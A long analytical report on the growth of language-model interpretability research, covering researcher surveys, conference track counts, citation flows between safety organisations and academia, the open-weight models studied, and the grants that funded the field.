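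Mechanistic interpretability was a theme of about five papers in the survey group, but it is not among the main themes reported for the most cited group. This may be partly because respondents could name work from anywhere, including blogs and machine learning conferences. Researchers also seem to value papers that give them a new way to think about models. Several influential papers introduced a metaphor, such as describing some layers of a language model as a memory in which patterns in the text retrieve stored information.

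### What researchers said

Between March and June 2024, 138 people completed the survey, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60% said interpretability research gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Only nine of the 138 respondents said it had no influence on their work. Researchers may be influenced in these ways without citing interpretability papers.

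Most respondents believed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than people who didn't, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better or because outsiders see only its best papers. Respondents considered it most useful for research on bias, where 72% called it very important, and on reasoning (63%). They considered it least useful for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant.

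The sample probably makes the field look more influential than it is, since people who care about interpretability are more likely to take a 12-minute survey about it. To reduce this bias, Mosbach and colleagues advertised on public mailing lists as well as through their own contacts. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, while only five respondents were full professors and one was a practitioner outside research. The answers therefore provide little evidence about how companies use interpretability in their products.

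### Growth of the track

The interpretability track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This 78% increase was the largest of any track that existed throughout the period. The conferences also grew. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) gives 1,323 papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 1,959 in 2023, which would put the track's share at 6.8% and 8.2%:

1.78 ≈ 1.48 × 1.20.

On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the growth in the count came from the conferences growing larger. The shares are slightly too high because the ACL totals appear to leave out short papers.

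The rise in share also depends on the EMNLP track on language modelling. If 27 of the 160 papers in 2023 were in that track and had little to do with interpretability, the other 133 would make up no larger a share than in 2020. The safety share at the three machine learning conferences roughly doubled over the same years, according to the tracker's language model classifier. Broad interpretability research was already well established at the language conferences and had less room to grow.

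Nobody seems to have repeated the citation study with later papers, and later track counts are scarce. *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a forum post that cites no official source, puts interpretability and analysis at 6.4% of that year's main track. *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (ACL, 2025) reports 1,699 main-track papers, so 6.4% would be about 109 papers. EMNLP accepted 1,811 papers in the same year, according to *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (ACL, 2025). If interpretability had the same share there, the two conferences together published about 225 interpretability papers, 1.4 times as many as in 2023.

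By these figures, the track's share has not risen since 2023 and may have fallen. But Joanne lists language modelling as a separate topic, with 6.6% of papers. Adding it to interpretability, as Mosbach and colleagues did for EMNLP 2023, would double the share to 13%. The choice of which areas to merge affects the share more than any change from 2020 to 2023 did.

Comparisons will become harder still. ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) mention that the shared review system for these conferences changed its keywords for research areas in May 2025. The 2026 call for papers in ACL's *Main Conference* includes a special theme on the explainability of language-processing models. This theme is separate from the interpretability track, even though its papers should focus on models' internal workings. The previous year's theme, on a different subject, had 41 papers in the main conference. If the new theme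 attracts as many, counting only the interpretability track could miss a large part of the research.

### Relevance to safety

Mosbach and colleagues measured the influence of a much broader field than safety-relevant interpretability. The same track label covers papers on how well a model handles Finnish grammar and papers on hidden deception.

The overall result is therefore compatible with almost any result for safety work. If a tenth of the 2,283 citations went to safety-relevant papers, all from within the track, and 70% of the citations to the other papers came from outside it, the overall share from outside would still be 63%.

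The study's starting set also leaves out NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the web, where safety research was more likely to appear. The classifier could label papers from those three conferences if they were linked to an ACL or EMNLP paper, but the graph does not cover them systematically.

Survey respondents could choose several reasons why interpretability matters. The four most popular were understanding models' limits and capabilities (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). "Developing safety mechanisms" was also an option, but it was not in the top four, so at most half of the respondents can have chosen it. Only 21 of the 138 respondents listed safety as one of their research areas, even though the survey's definition of safety included privacy and misinformation.

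## Academic citations of work by safety organisations

Mosbach and colleagues compared citations between subjects, so their results don't show how much university researchers build on interpretability work from safety organisations. Nobody seems to have measured this since. The tracker's developers suggest measuring it in future work, including whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones.

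Citation databases work best with papers, but safety organisations have published some of their most influential interpretability research as web articles. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives three reasons for this. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, collected them in 2023 from safety researchers outside academia, who said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, adds that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

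### Four influential works

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) breaks the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, into parts that researchers can study separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses small networks to study how a network can store more features than it has neurons, which would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

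*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) came from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. It explains how the language model GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, as when it completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer.

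| Work | Web article | arXiv preprint | Conference record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework* | 22 December 2021 | – | – |
| *Toy Models* | 14 September 2022 | 21 September 2022 | – |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | – | 1 November 2022 | NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 4 October 2023 | – | – |

The two works that exist only as web articles are the most likely to be left out of a citation count. Data Leverage References, a small online bibliography, marks its entry for *A Mathematical Framework* "Not found in external databases". Other databases may list the article, but a study that matches citations by DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to papers, would miss any web article without one.

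The other two works each have more than one record. *Toy Models* has a web version and an arXiv copy with its own DOI, and a database that treats them as separate works will split the citations between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* has at least three records, including a NeurIPS listing. The preprint's abstract describes 26 attention heads, while the ICLR version's describes 28.

Awesome LLM Papers, an online list, lists 49 citations for the preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The figure has no date or source, so it can't show growth, and it may cover only one of the three records. There seem to be no published, dated counts that compare the four works or separate citations by university authors from the rest. Making such a count would require merging the duplicate records and looking up where the citing authors worked.

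Some indirect evidence suggests that researchers outside the field cite safety work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a collection of roughly 8,000 papers that each cited at least three papers from an initial set of about 350 safety papers. Claude, Anthropic's language model, confidently classified about 3,000 of the 8,000 as safety papers. The other 5,000 or so, over 60%, cited several safety papers without clearly belonging to the field.

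However, the starting list covered all of AI safety, not just work by safety organisations. A few famous papers could also account for many of the 8,000. One of the best known, the 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, according to a commenter on another LessWrong post. According to the Claude post, the method also underrepresents blog posts and other work without an arXiv copy, which would include two of the four works above.

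### Sparse autoencoders after 2023

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups to *Towards Monosemanticity*, all from 2024. At least seven came from AI companies or non-profits: Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Apollo Research. One of the eleven was a tweet announcing a set of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model.

Much of the early follow-up seems to have come from organisations that already worked closely together. But Saphra and Wiegreffe's list can't be used to estimate what proportion came from universities. They chose the examples to illustrate how Anthropic's work sets the agenda for the mechanistic interpretability community, so they had little reason to include researchers outside that community.

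The method reached the main conferences quickly. "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models", another early paper, co-written by Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research, appeared at ICLR 2024. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* now lists 44 papers under sparse coding and 12 on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, but it doesn't separate university papers from the others.

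Someone could run a direct test with the full texts that the tracker's developers retrieved, by selecting the university papers that use sparse autoencoders and searching their reference lists for *Towards Monosemanticity*. This would avoid the problem with web articles, because a reference list includes a cited work whether or not a database has a record of it.

The results would still need careful interpretation, because the idea of sparse representations is older than Anthropic's article. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven earlier language-processing papers on the subject, published between 2018 and 2023, so a university group could have come to the method through that work.

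The same person can also belong to both a safety organisation and a university. Trenton Bricken, the first-listed author of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), submitted a doctoral thesis at Harvard, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). If the thesis cites the article, a count by affiliation would record the citation as Harvard building on Anthropic's research.

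### The word "mechanistic" and the question of credit

Language-processing researchers occasionally used "mechanism" for an algorithm inside a network before "mechanistic interpretability" became a term. Chris Olah, who coined the term for the 2020 Circuits articles, has since explained that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps. Most interpretability research on images used saliency maps at the time, but many researchers had begun to distrust them.

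*A Mathematical Framework* gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability in 2021. It compared the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer tries to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The definition doesn't specify which methods qualify, and researchers came to use the term for almost any inspection of a model's internals. A few have argued for a much stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. This would exclude most early work given that name, including the research on the pair of attention heads that predicts the rest of "Dursley".

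When the Circuits researchers turned to language models, language-processing researchers were already doing similar work. They had published analyses of neural networks since at least 2016 and started a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers differed from the language-processing researchers more in culture than in method. Many newcomers came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda avoided a strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability and explained that it "feels distinct" from other work. In this sense, the label depends on both a paper's content and who wrote it.

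The older community complained that the newer one overlooked its work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected in 2023 that a paper on controlling language models failed to engage with about five years of research on the topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example that is easier to check: Nanda's guide credited activation patching, a technique that replaces some of a network's activations to see how its output changes, to the ROME paper on fact editing, although two other groups had used the technique in 2020.

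Most of the complaints Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are social media posts, which show that people were annoyed but not how often papers left out relevant references. They also credit the newcomers' work on induction heads with explaining how two attention heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described individual heads. Many language-processing researchers didn't know about the newer research because so much of it appeared on forums.

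Machine learning papers in general may also have cited little language research. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited papers from the computer vision conference CVPR as cited papers from any of the ACL conferences.

The mechanistic interpretability community seems not to have published a reply to Saphra and Wiegreffe. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, before their paper appeared, Nanda conceded that researchers in his community were submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to the specialised tracks at language conferences. ACL's preprint policy had put some of them off, and ACL has since changed it. Transformer repeats the complaint about reinvented methods, but it draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, so it isn't independent evidence.

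### Adjusting for the size of each group

To measure the flow properly, a study would count citations in both directions between safety organisations and academia, as well as within each group. It would then compare these counts with those expected from the number of papers each group has published. For example, if safety organisations had published 200 interpretability papers and academics 800, and the source of a paper made no difference to how often it was cited, about 20% of each group's citations to these papers would go to work by safety organisations.

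| Citing papers | Citations to safety organisations | Citations to academia |
|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | 1,200 | 800 |
| Academia | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Academics cite each other more than they cite safety organisations, but they also have four times as many papers to cite. If authors chose references at random, a fifth of all citations would go to safety organisations. Dividing the actual number by this expectation gives

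academia to safety organisations: 1,600 / (4,000 × 0.2) = 2.0

safety organisations to academia: 800 / (2,000 × 0.8) = 0.5.

Academics therefore cite work by safety organisations twice as often as expected from its volume, while safety organisations cite academic work half as often as expected. This pattern would fit the complaint about neglected earlier research, but it could also arise because everyone, including academics, finds the safety organisations' papers more useful.

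To separate these explanations, the study could replace each group's share of papers with its share of citations received. In this example, safety organisations receive 2,800 of the 6,000 citations, so we would expect them to receive 4,000 × 2,800 / 6,000 ≈ 1,867 of the 4,000 citations made by academics. They receive 1,600, so academics cite them heavily, but 14% less than expected from the work's overall popularity.

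Missing web articles could change the result considerably. Suppose that 20 of the 200 safety papers are web articles, and that they receive half of the academic citations to safety organisations. A database that leaves them out would give a ratio of

800 / (3,200 × 180 / 980) ≈ 1.4

instead of 2.0. The database would have lost only 2% of the papers, but they include some of the most cited. A real study would also have to calculate the expected numbers separately for each year, since a paper can't cite work that doesn't exist yet.

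Papers with authors from both groups would need a separate category. *Toy Models* lists both Anthropic and Harvard, and the author list of Sharkey and colleagues is even more mixed. *What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science PhD students of co-authorship in 200 safety papers, suggests that this category matters. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the best-connected quarter. Putting them all in one group could noticeably change the measured flow.

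Another option is to define the groups by citation patterns. *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks* (2024) groups papers by the sources they share and the later papers that cite them, then follows the groups over time. This works well for finding schools of research that ignore each other. But it can't replace affiliations here, because groups formed from citation patterns tend to cite themselves regardless of who employs the researchers.

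### Courtesy citations

The PhD students decided against a citation analysis, partly because a citation is more ambiguous than a co-authored paper. An author may cite a paper to build on it, to criticise it, or as a courtesy to a well-known group or a likely reviewer. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who work at universities and a research institute, cite all four works traced above. Their paper would add one academic citation to each count, although it discusses the works as part of the field's history and doesn't use their methods.

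Semantic Scholar's labels help to tell these cases apart because they separate background citations from uses of a method. In the invented example, suppose 200 of the academic citations to safety organisations and 600 of those to academia are for methods. The ratio for methods would be 200 / (800 × 0.2) = 1.25, so most of the apparent preference for safety organisations' work would come from background citations.

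The labels can't recover citations that authors never made. This becomes a bigger problem as a method spreads, because later users may cite a recent implementation instead of the original work, or cite nothing at all. This has already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that yearly preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it went from a safety topic to standard practice. If the same happens with sparse autoencoders, direct citations of the original articles could level off while more researchers use the method.

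## Which models the papers study

Researchers outside an AI company can train a sparse autoencoder only on a model whose weights they have. The release of better open-weight models may therefore explain more of the growth in interpretability papers than the influence of safety organisations does. If so, papers should have followed soon after the releases, and many of them should study the new models.

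### Why research on internals needs weights

A commercial chat interface takes in text and returns text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change in a weight or activation would affect the output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

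In one example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They set three neurons at layer 16 to the value 10, and the model's next word is "lie". A chat interface doesn't let users change values partway through the model's computation.

A study of behaviour needs only the text a model produces, so a researcher can use a commercial interface to test, for example, whether a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that this works only in principle, because the company may change the model without changing its name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between two versions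 dated three months apart in 2023. Hidden instructions or filters may also cause the behaviour, instead of the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models insufficient for mechanistic work, and open weights only sometimes sufficient, because explaining how a mechanism developed may also require the training data.

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) read 137 papers that used closed models and found that nearly all only prompted the model. Of the 258 papers they read that needed access to a model's weights, 27% examined the model's internals.

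Limited access to models is a particular problem for safety research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that researchers often justify the field by concerns about the most powerful models, but that companies keep many of those models closed.

### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far the models in interpretability papers lag behind the best ones. Their ICLR 2025 paper starts from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They removed surveys, tutorials and other works without model experiments, papers that studied only closed, custom or non-transformer models, and anything published before 2019. For each of the 184 remaining papers, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied, by parameter count.

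They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. They took scores from public leaderboards. A few models, mostly relatives of BERT, had no score, so they estimated one from the scores of similarly sized models.

Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied a model that scored below 40%. Few studied models that scored 70% or more, although several such models were available by 2024. The strongest open-weight model at the time of the survey was Llama 3.1 405B, and the best closed models scored higher.

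The survey also compares model sizes. In 2019 and 2020, the median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied in the papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this as a growing gap, but their chart shows a ratio of 67.7 for a year in between, apparently 2022, so the gap widened and then narrowed. This may be because very large models, such as the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, were released in 2022.

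The sample consists of papers that one group of reviewers chose to cite, so it is not random. Reviewers tend to cite well-known studies, and many well-known studies of circuits used small models. But recording only the largest model in each paper biases the results toward larger models, because it leaves out the smaller ones the paper relied on. The comparison with Llama 3.1 is also somewhat unfair, because Meta released it in July 2024, too late for almost any paper in the review to use.

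### Why researchers use small models

Cost is one reason. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter,

memory for the weights = number of parameters × 2 bytes.

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and needs about 0.2 GB of memory, which any laptop has. Llama 3.1 8B needs 16 GB and fits on one good graphics processor. The 405B version needs 810 GB, so the researcher has to spread the experiment across at least eleven processors with 80 GB each. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such experiments prohibitively expensive for most academic laboratories.

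Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also blame engineering barriers for the use of small models, and they built NDIF to remove those barriers. NDIF keeps large models running on shared machines, and researchers send it experiments. The team therefore has a reason to emphasise the barriers, and its survey does not show why the researchers chose small models.

Some researchers may have thought small models were good enough. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms in a circuit tend to reappear in larger models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models and found that the design of the attention mechanism predicted a circuit's shape better than parameter count did. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, includes GPT-2 small because so many researchers have studied it, but warns that this model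 may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models.

### Later counts

There seems to be no later survey of the same kind, but two counts cover related topics. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers, up to July 2025, on syntactic knowledge in language models. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in these papers, or 58% with its variants included. The four most studied models are BERT, two of its variants and GPT-2. These shares combine all years, and the more recent papers mostly study models that generate text, as GPT-2 does.

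*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers a far larger literature. Dunivin used trained classifiers to find 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or studied one. In 2026, 87.2% of the papers that used several model families included an open-weight one. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 62.1% of them, and Llama in 41.3%, down from 58.7% in 2024. These papers show how quickly researchers can switch to a new model when their work allows it, though most are not about interpretability.

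Judging by individual papers, interpretability researchers seem to have added newer models without dropping the old ones. MIB tests Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B alongside GPT-2 small. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. By 2025, 8-billion-parameter models had become a normal choice, though they were still far smaller than the largest open models.

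### Releases and tools

| Date | Release | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | A strong model for analysing text, soon the standard subject for probing |
| February–November 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Text generation, with up to 1.5 billion parameters |
| 2022 | TransformerLens | A library for reading and changing activations |
| February 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | Up to 65 billion parameters, for approved researchers |
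| April 2023 | Pythia (EleutherAI) | Models of many sizes, with copies saved throughout training |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Chat versions, with up to 70 billion parameters |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | More capable small models |
| July 2024 | Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Ready-trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 |
| July 2024 | NNsight and NDIF | Experiments on large models over the internet |
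| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | A model that writes out its reasoning |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Models of many sizes |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | OpenAI's return to open-weight language models |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | A smaller, open version of a previously closed model |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* dates the largest version to 5 November 2019. Companies also change their release policies. RedMonk's *open weight models* (2026) reports that Meta moved from the open Llama to the closed Muse Spark, and that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than K2. Researchers therefore can't count on a steady supply of new open models, although they can keep using the ones they have already downloaded.

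TransformerLens gives researchers named places in the model where they can read or replace activations, so they don't have to write code for this in each experiment. NNsight does the same for a wider range of networks. In the "truth" example, it reduces the code for the intervention from six lines to three. That makes little difference to an experienced programmer, but NNsight can also send the experiment to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, experiments on models with 3 billion parameters or more ran faster through NDIF than on a high-performance computing node reserved for one user, even excluding the time taken to load the model on that node.

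Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing. Gemma Scope provides trained ones for Gemma 2, so anyone who wants to study that model's features can download them instead.

Usage figures would show how much the tools mattered, but none seem to be available for interpretability papers. Citations would be an imperfect substitute, since many authors thank a library's developers without citing a paper. *Architecture, Not Scale*, for example, thanks the community for TransformerLens.

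### The case that availability drove growth

The release of model weights would have led more people to study model internals even if no funder or conference rewarded the work. Before companies released weights, only their own staff could study the internals of their models. Afterwards, a doctoral student could do it with one graphics processor, and two groups could run the same experiment on the same model, which made research on language models easier to build on.

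The history of research on syntax only partly supports the argument, because the availability of models made the research possible but didn't sustain interest in it. Graichen and colleagues found that the number of papers rose quickly after BERT came out, peaked in 2022 and then fell, although BERT was still available and better models kept arriving. Part of the fall may reflect doubts about the method. An influential 2022 critique argued that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and the number of studies that probed models like BERT fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023.

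A lack of public weights can't be the only reason mechanistic interpretability didn't grow much earlier. GPT-2's weights were public in 2019, but the steepest growth came after 2023. *Interpretability in the Wild*, Redwood Research's study of GPT-2 small, appeared three years after OpenAI released the model.

A defender of the availability argument can reply that researchers needed more than access to a model's weights. They can only study how a model performs a task if it can perform that task, and GPT-2 can't reliably follow instructions or refuse a dangerous request. Researchers who wanted to study such behaviour needed a capable chat model, and Llama 2 was among the first they could download. They also needed methods, tools and affordable computing. The argument leads to different predictions depending on which of these requirements limited the research.

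| Main cause | When papers should increase | Which models they should study |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Soon after BERT and GPT-2 | Any open model, capable or not |
| Capable open chat models | From late 2023, after Llama 2 | Mostly recent models, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Tools and cheap computing | From 2022, and faster from 2024 | Old and new models, especially those the tools support |

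The timing of the rise is strong evidence against the availability of model weights alone as the explanation. It fits the arrival of capable chat models well, because a project begun in autumn 2023 would typically reach a conference in 2024. It also fits the arrival of new tools, since TransformerLens came out shortly before the rise and Gemma Scope during it.

At least until early 2024, the papers tended to study models used as research tools rather than chat models. The arXiv query returned 81 papers from 2022 and 257 from 2024. If 60.6% of the 2024 papers used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, the same share as in the survey, that would be about 156 papers, nearly twice the total for 2022. If so, work on more capable models can't explain all of the growth. Newly released weights may still have contributed, because some low-scoring models were recent. Pythia, for example, came out in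 2023 with features designed for this kind of research.

The continued use of GPT-2 is also weaker evidence than it seems that better tools drove the growth in research. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made many people curious or worried about language models, and newcomers would naturally start with a small model that others had already studied. Rising interest would produce more papers on GPT-2 even if the tools had not improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar combination in BERT's time, when the new models created both a need for interpretability research and an opportunity to do it.

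Dunivin estimates that, among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no observed link to China. These estimates adjust for differences such as publication date and field. Anyone can download open-weight models such as Qwen, so the gap must come from something other than access, such as language, cost or what colleagues use.

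Counting the models studied in interpretability papers each year would help to choose between the explanations. If capable open models drove the growth, most of the additional papers since 2023 should study models released in the previous year or two. If tools drove it, Gemma 2 should appear far more often in papers on sparse autoencoders than in other research, because Gemma Scope provides sparse autoencoders for it.

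Even if the result clearly favoured tools, funding could still have played a role. The US National Science Foundation gave a grant to support NNsight and NDIF, and Open Philanthropy supported several of the developers.

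## Grants, fellowships and venues as incentives

Researchers may take up interpretability because it can earn them a grant, a fellowship, a place at a conference or a job. Such a reward adds to the field's growth only if it produces an incentive response, meaning interpretability research that nobody would have done without it. Funders' records show who received money and when, but not what the recipients would have done otherwise.

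### Grant programmes that named interpretability

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intended. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the programme, made interpretability one of four research directions and offered up to $1 million over two years. Applications closed on 10 January 2022.

Chris Olah wrote the description of the interpretability direction in *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted online. He wanted research that translates a network's parameters into algorithms a person can understand, and recommended studying individual features and circuits as a low-risk starting point. He also asked whether a network whose neurons respond to several unrelated things could be "unfolded" into one whose neurons don't. Sparse autoencoders later became the most popular attempt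 at this. The best-known papers on the question came from Anthropic, which is not among the recipients Open Philanthropy names, so the programme anticipated this research but did not fund it.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the awards to April 2022 and gives a total of $14.5 million, which Open Philanthropy later raised to $15.7 million. Five of the 23 recipients now named are listed under interpretability, all at universities. There is no breakdown of the money by research direction.

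The US National Science Foundation (NSF) followed in February 2023 with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years, in awards of up to $1.5 million. The call mentioned that safety may sometimes require new methods for interpreting a model's internal logic. But applicants also had to define a safety property for a whole system and show how they would check it, a requirement that suits research on self-driving cars better than a study of circuits in a language model. On 31 October, NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, to 11 projects on subjects such as home robots, power systems and autonomous vehicles. It described none of them as interpretability research. Open Philanthropy gave the programme $5 million, so adding the two funders' totals could count that money twice.

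OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI named interpretability as a research direction and gave a lie detector for AI as an example. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, so the grants were more likely to change what researchers work on than a programme that mainly supports established specialists. The programme launched on 14 December 2023 and applications closed on 18 February, according to a post by one of the organisers (For Our Posterity, *Superalignment Fast Grants*).

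In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned a much larger round, setting aside roughly $40 million for the 21 research areas listed in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Seven of those areas were in a group called "model transparency", and applications closed on 15 April. The funder warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its concerns about AI systems with unintended goals. A researcher who already studied model internals would therefore have had a reason to present the same experiments as safety research.

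The UK government also launched a fund of over £15 million on 30 July 2025, according to AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round eventually awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The money came from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear how much went to interpretability.

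Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has since devoted a programme to the topic. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour, with a deadline of 26 May 2026.

### Fellowships, venues and jobs

Fellowships such as MATS can influence a researcher's topic more directly than grants to established professors, because a fellow assigned to an interpretability researcher will probably write about interpretability. MATS led more of the tracker's safety papers than any other organisation, but many of its fellows may have wanted to work on safety before they applied.

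Grants and fellowships also overlap. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* records $737,000 awarded in September 2024 to a group led by Atticus Geiger for interpretability research, teaching materials and a mentorship programme. Part of the grant's effect would therefore appear in papers by people who never received a grant.

Conferences encourage work on a topic by creating tracks and workshops for it. An interpretability track, like the one at ACL and EMNLP, shows authors that the organisers expect such papers and will look for reviewers who understand them. A workshop offers a quicker and often easier way to get a paper accepted. But organisers also create tracks and workshops because researchers are already writing the papers. The yearly arXiv count had already more than tripled between 2020 and the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2024,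 so the workshop can't have caused that rise, though it may have sped up later growth.

Prizes seem to have been a smaller incentive. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call lists the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition and a UK bounty programme for new evaluations among other sources of funding. Neither was specifically for interpretability.

Jobs may matter more, because a salary lasts longer than a prize and a student can prepare for a job years in advance. However, Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at one of five large AI companies and less than 3% at each of the other four. Even a small team can attract many applicants, and experience with the internals of language models may help with other jobs too. Nobody seems to have counted vacancies for interpretability researchers by year, so there are no annual figures to compare with the number of papers.

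### The 37-fold gap between papers and grants

The author who ran the arXiv query in 2026 also compiled a list of 79 AI safety grants worth $763.6 million. Only $1.04 million of this is classed as interpretability. To compare topics, the author worked out how many papers the field produced per dollar on average and applied that rate to each topic's grants:

gap = (interpretability papers / interpretability grants) / (all papers / all grants).

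There were 36.9 times as many interpretability papers as would be expected from the grants. The author concludes that interpretability research has far outpaced its funding.

Funders' records show that the list's total for the topic, $1.04 million, is too low. Open Philanthropy awarded $2.64 million over four years to EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the Pythia models, for interpretability research led by Nora Belrose. That grant is two and a half times the list's total. Open Philanthropy also gave Northeastern University $1.10 million for David Bau's research on interpreting language models, which also exceeds the total.

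Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* records a $116,072 grant for mechanistic interpretability in September 2023. The university had already received $562,128 from Open Philanthropy for the same research. Open Philanthropy also gave Harvard $1 million to study, among other things, whether language models form an internal picture of the user. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates this award to January 2024. Open Philanthropy gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent work.

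| Recipient | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 1 | $2,642,273 |
| Northeastern University | 3 | $1,773,217 |
| Harvard University | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Geiger's research group | 1 | $737,000 |
| Neel Nanda | 1 | $70,000 |
| **Total** | **7** | **$6,222,490** |

These seven grants come to six times the list's figure. If the field's average number of papers per dollar stays about the same, using them instead lowers the gap to

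36.9 × 1.04 / 6.22 ≈ 6.2.

Counting grants filed under other headings would lower the gap further. If Open Philanthropy divided the $15.7 million from its 2021 call equally among the 23 named recipients, the five in interpretability received about $3.4 million. Adding this would bring the total to $9.6 million and the gap to about 4.

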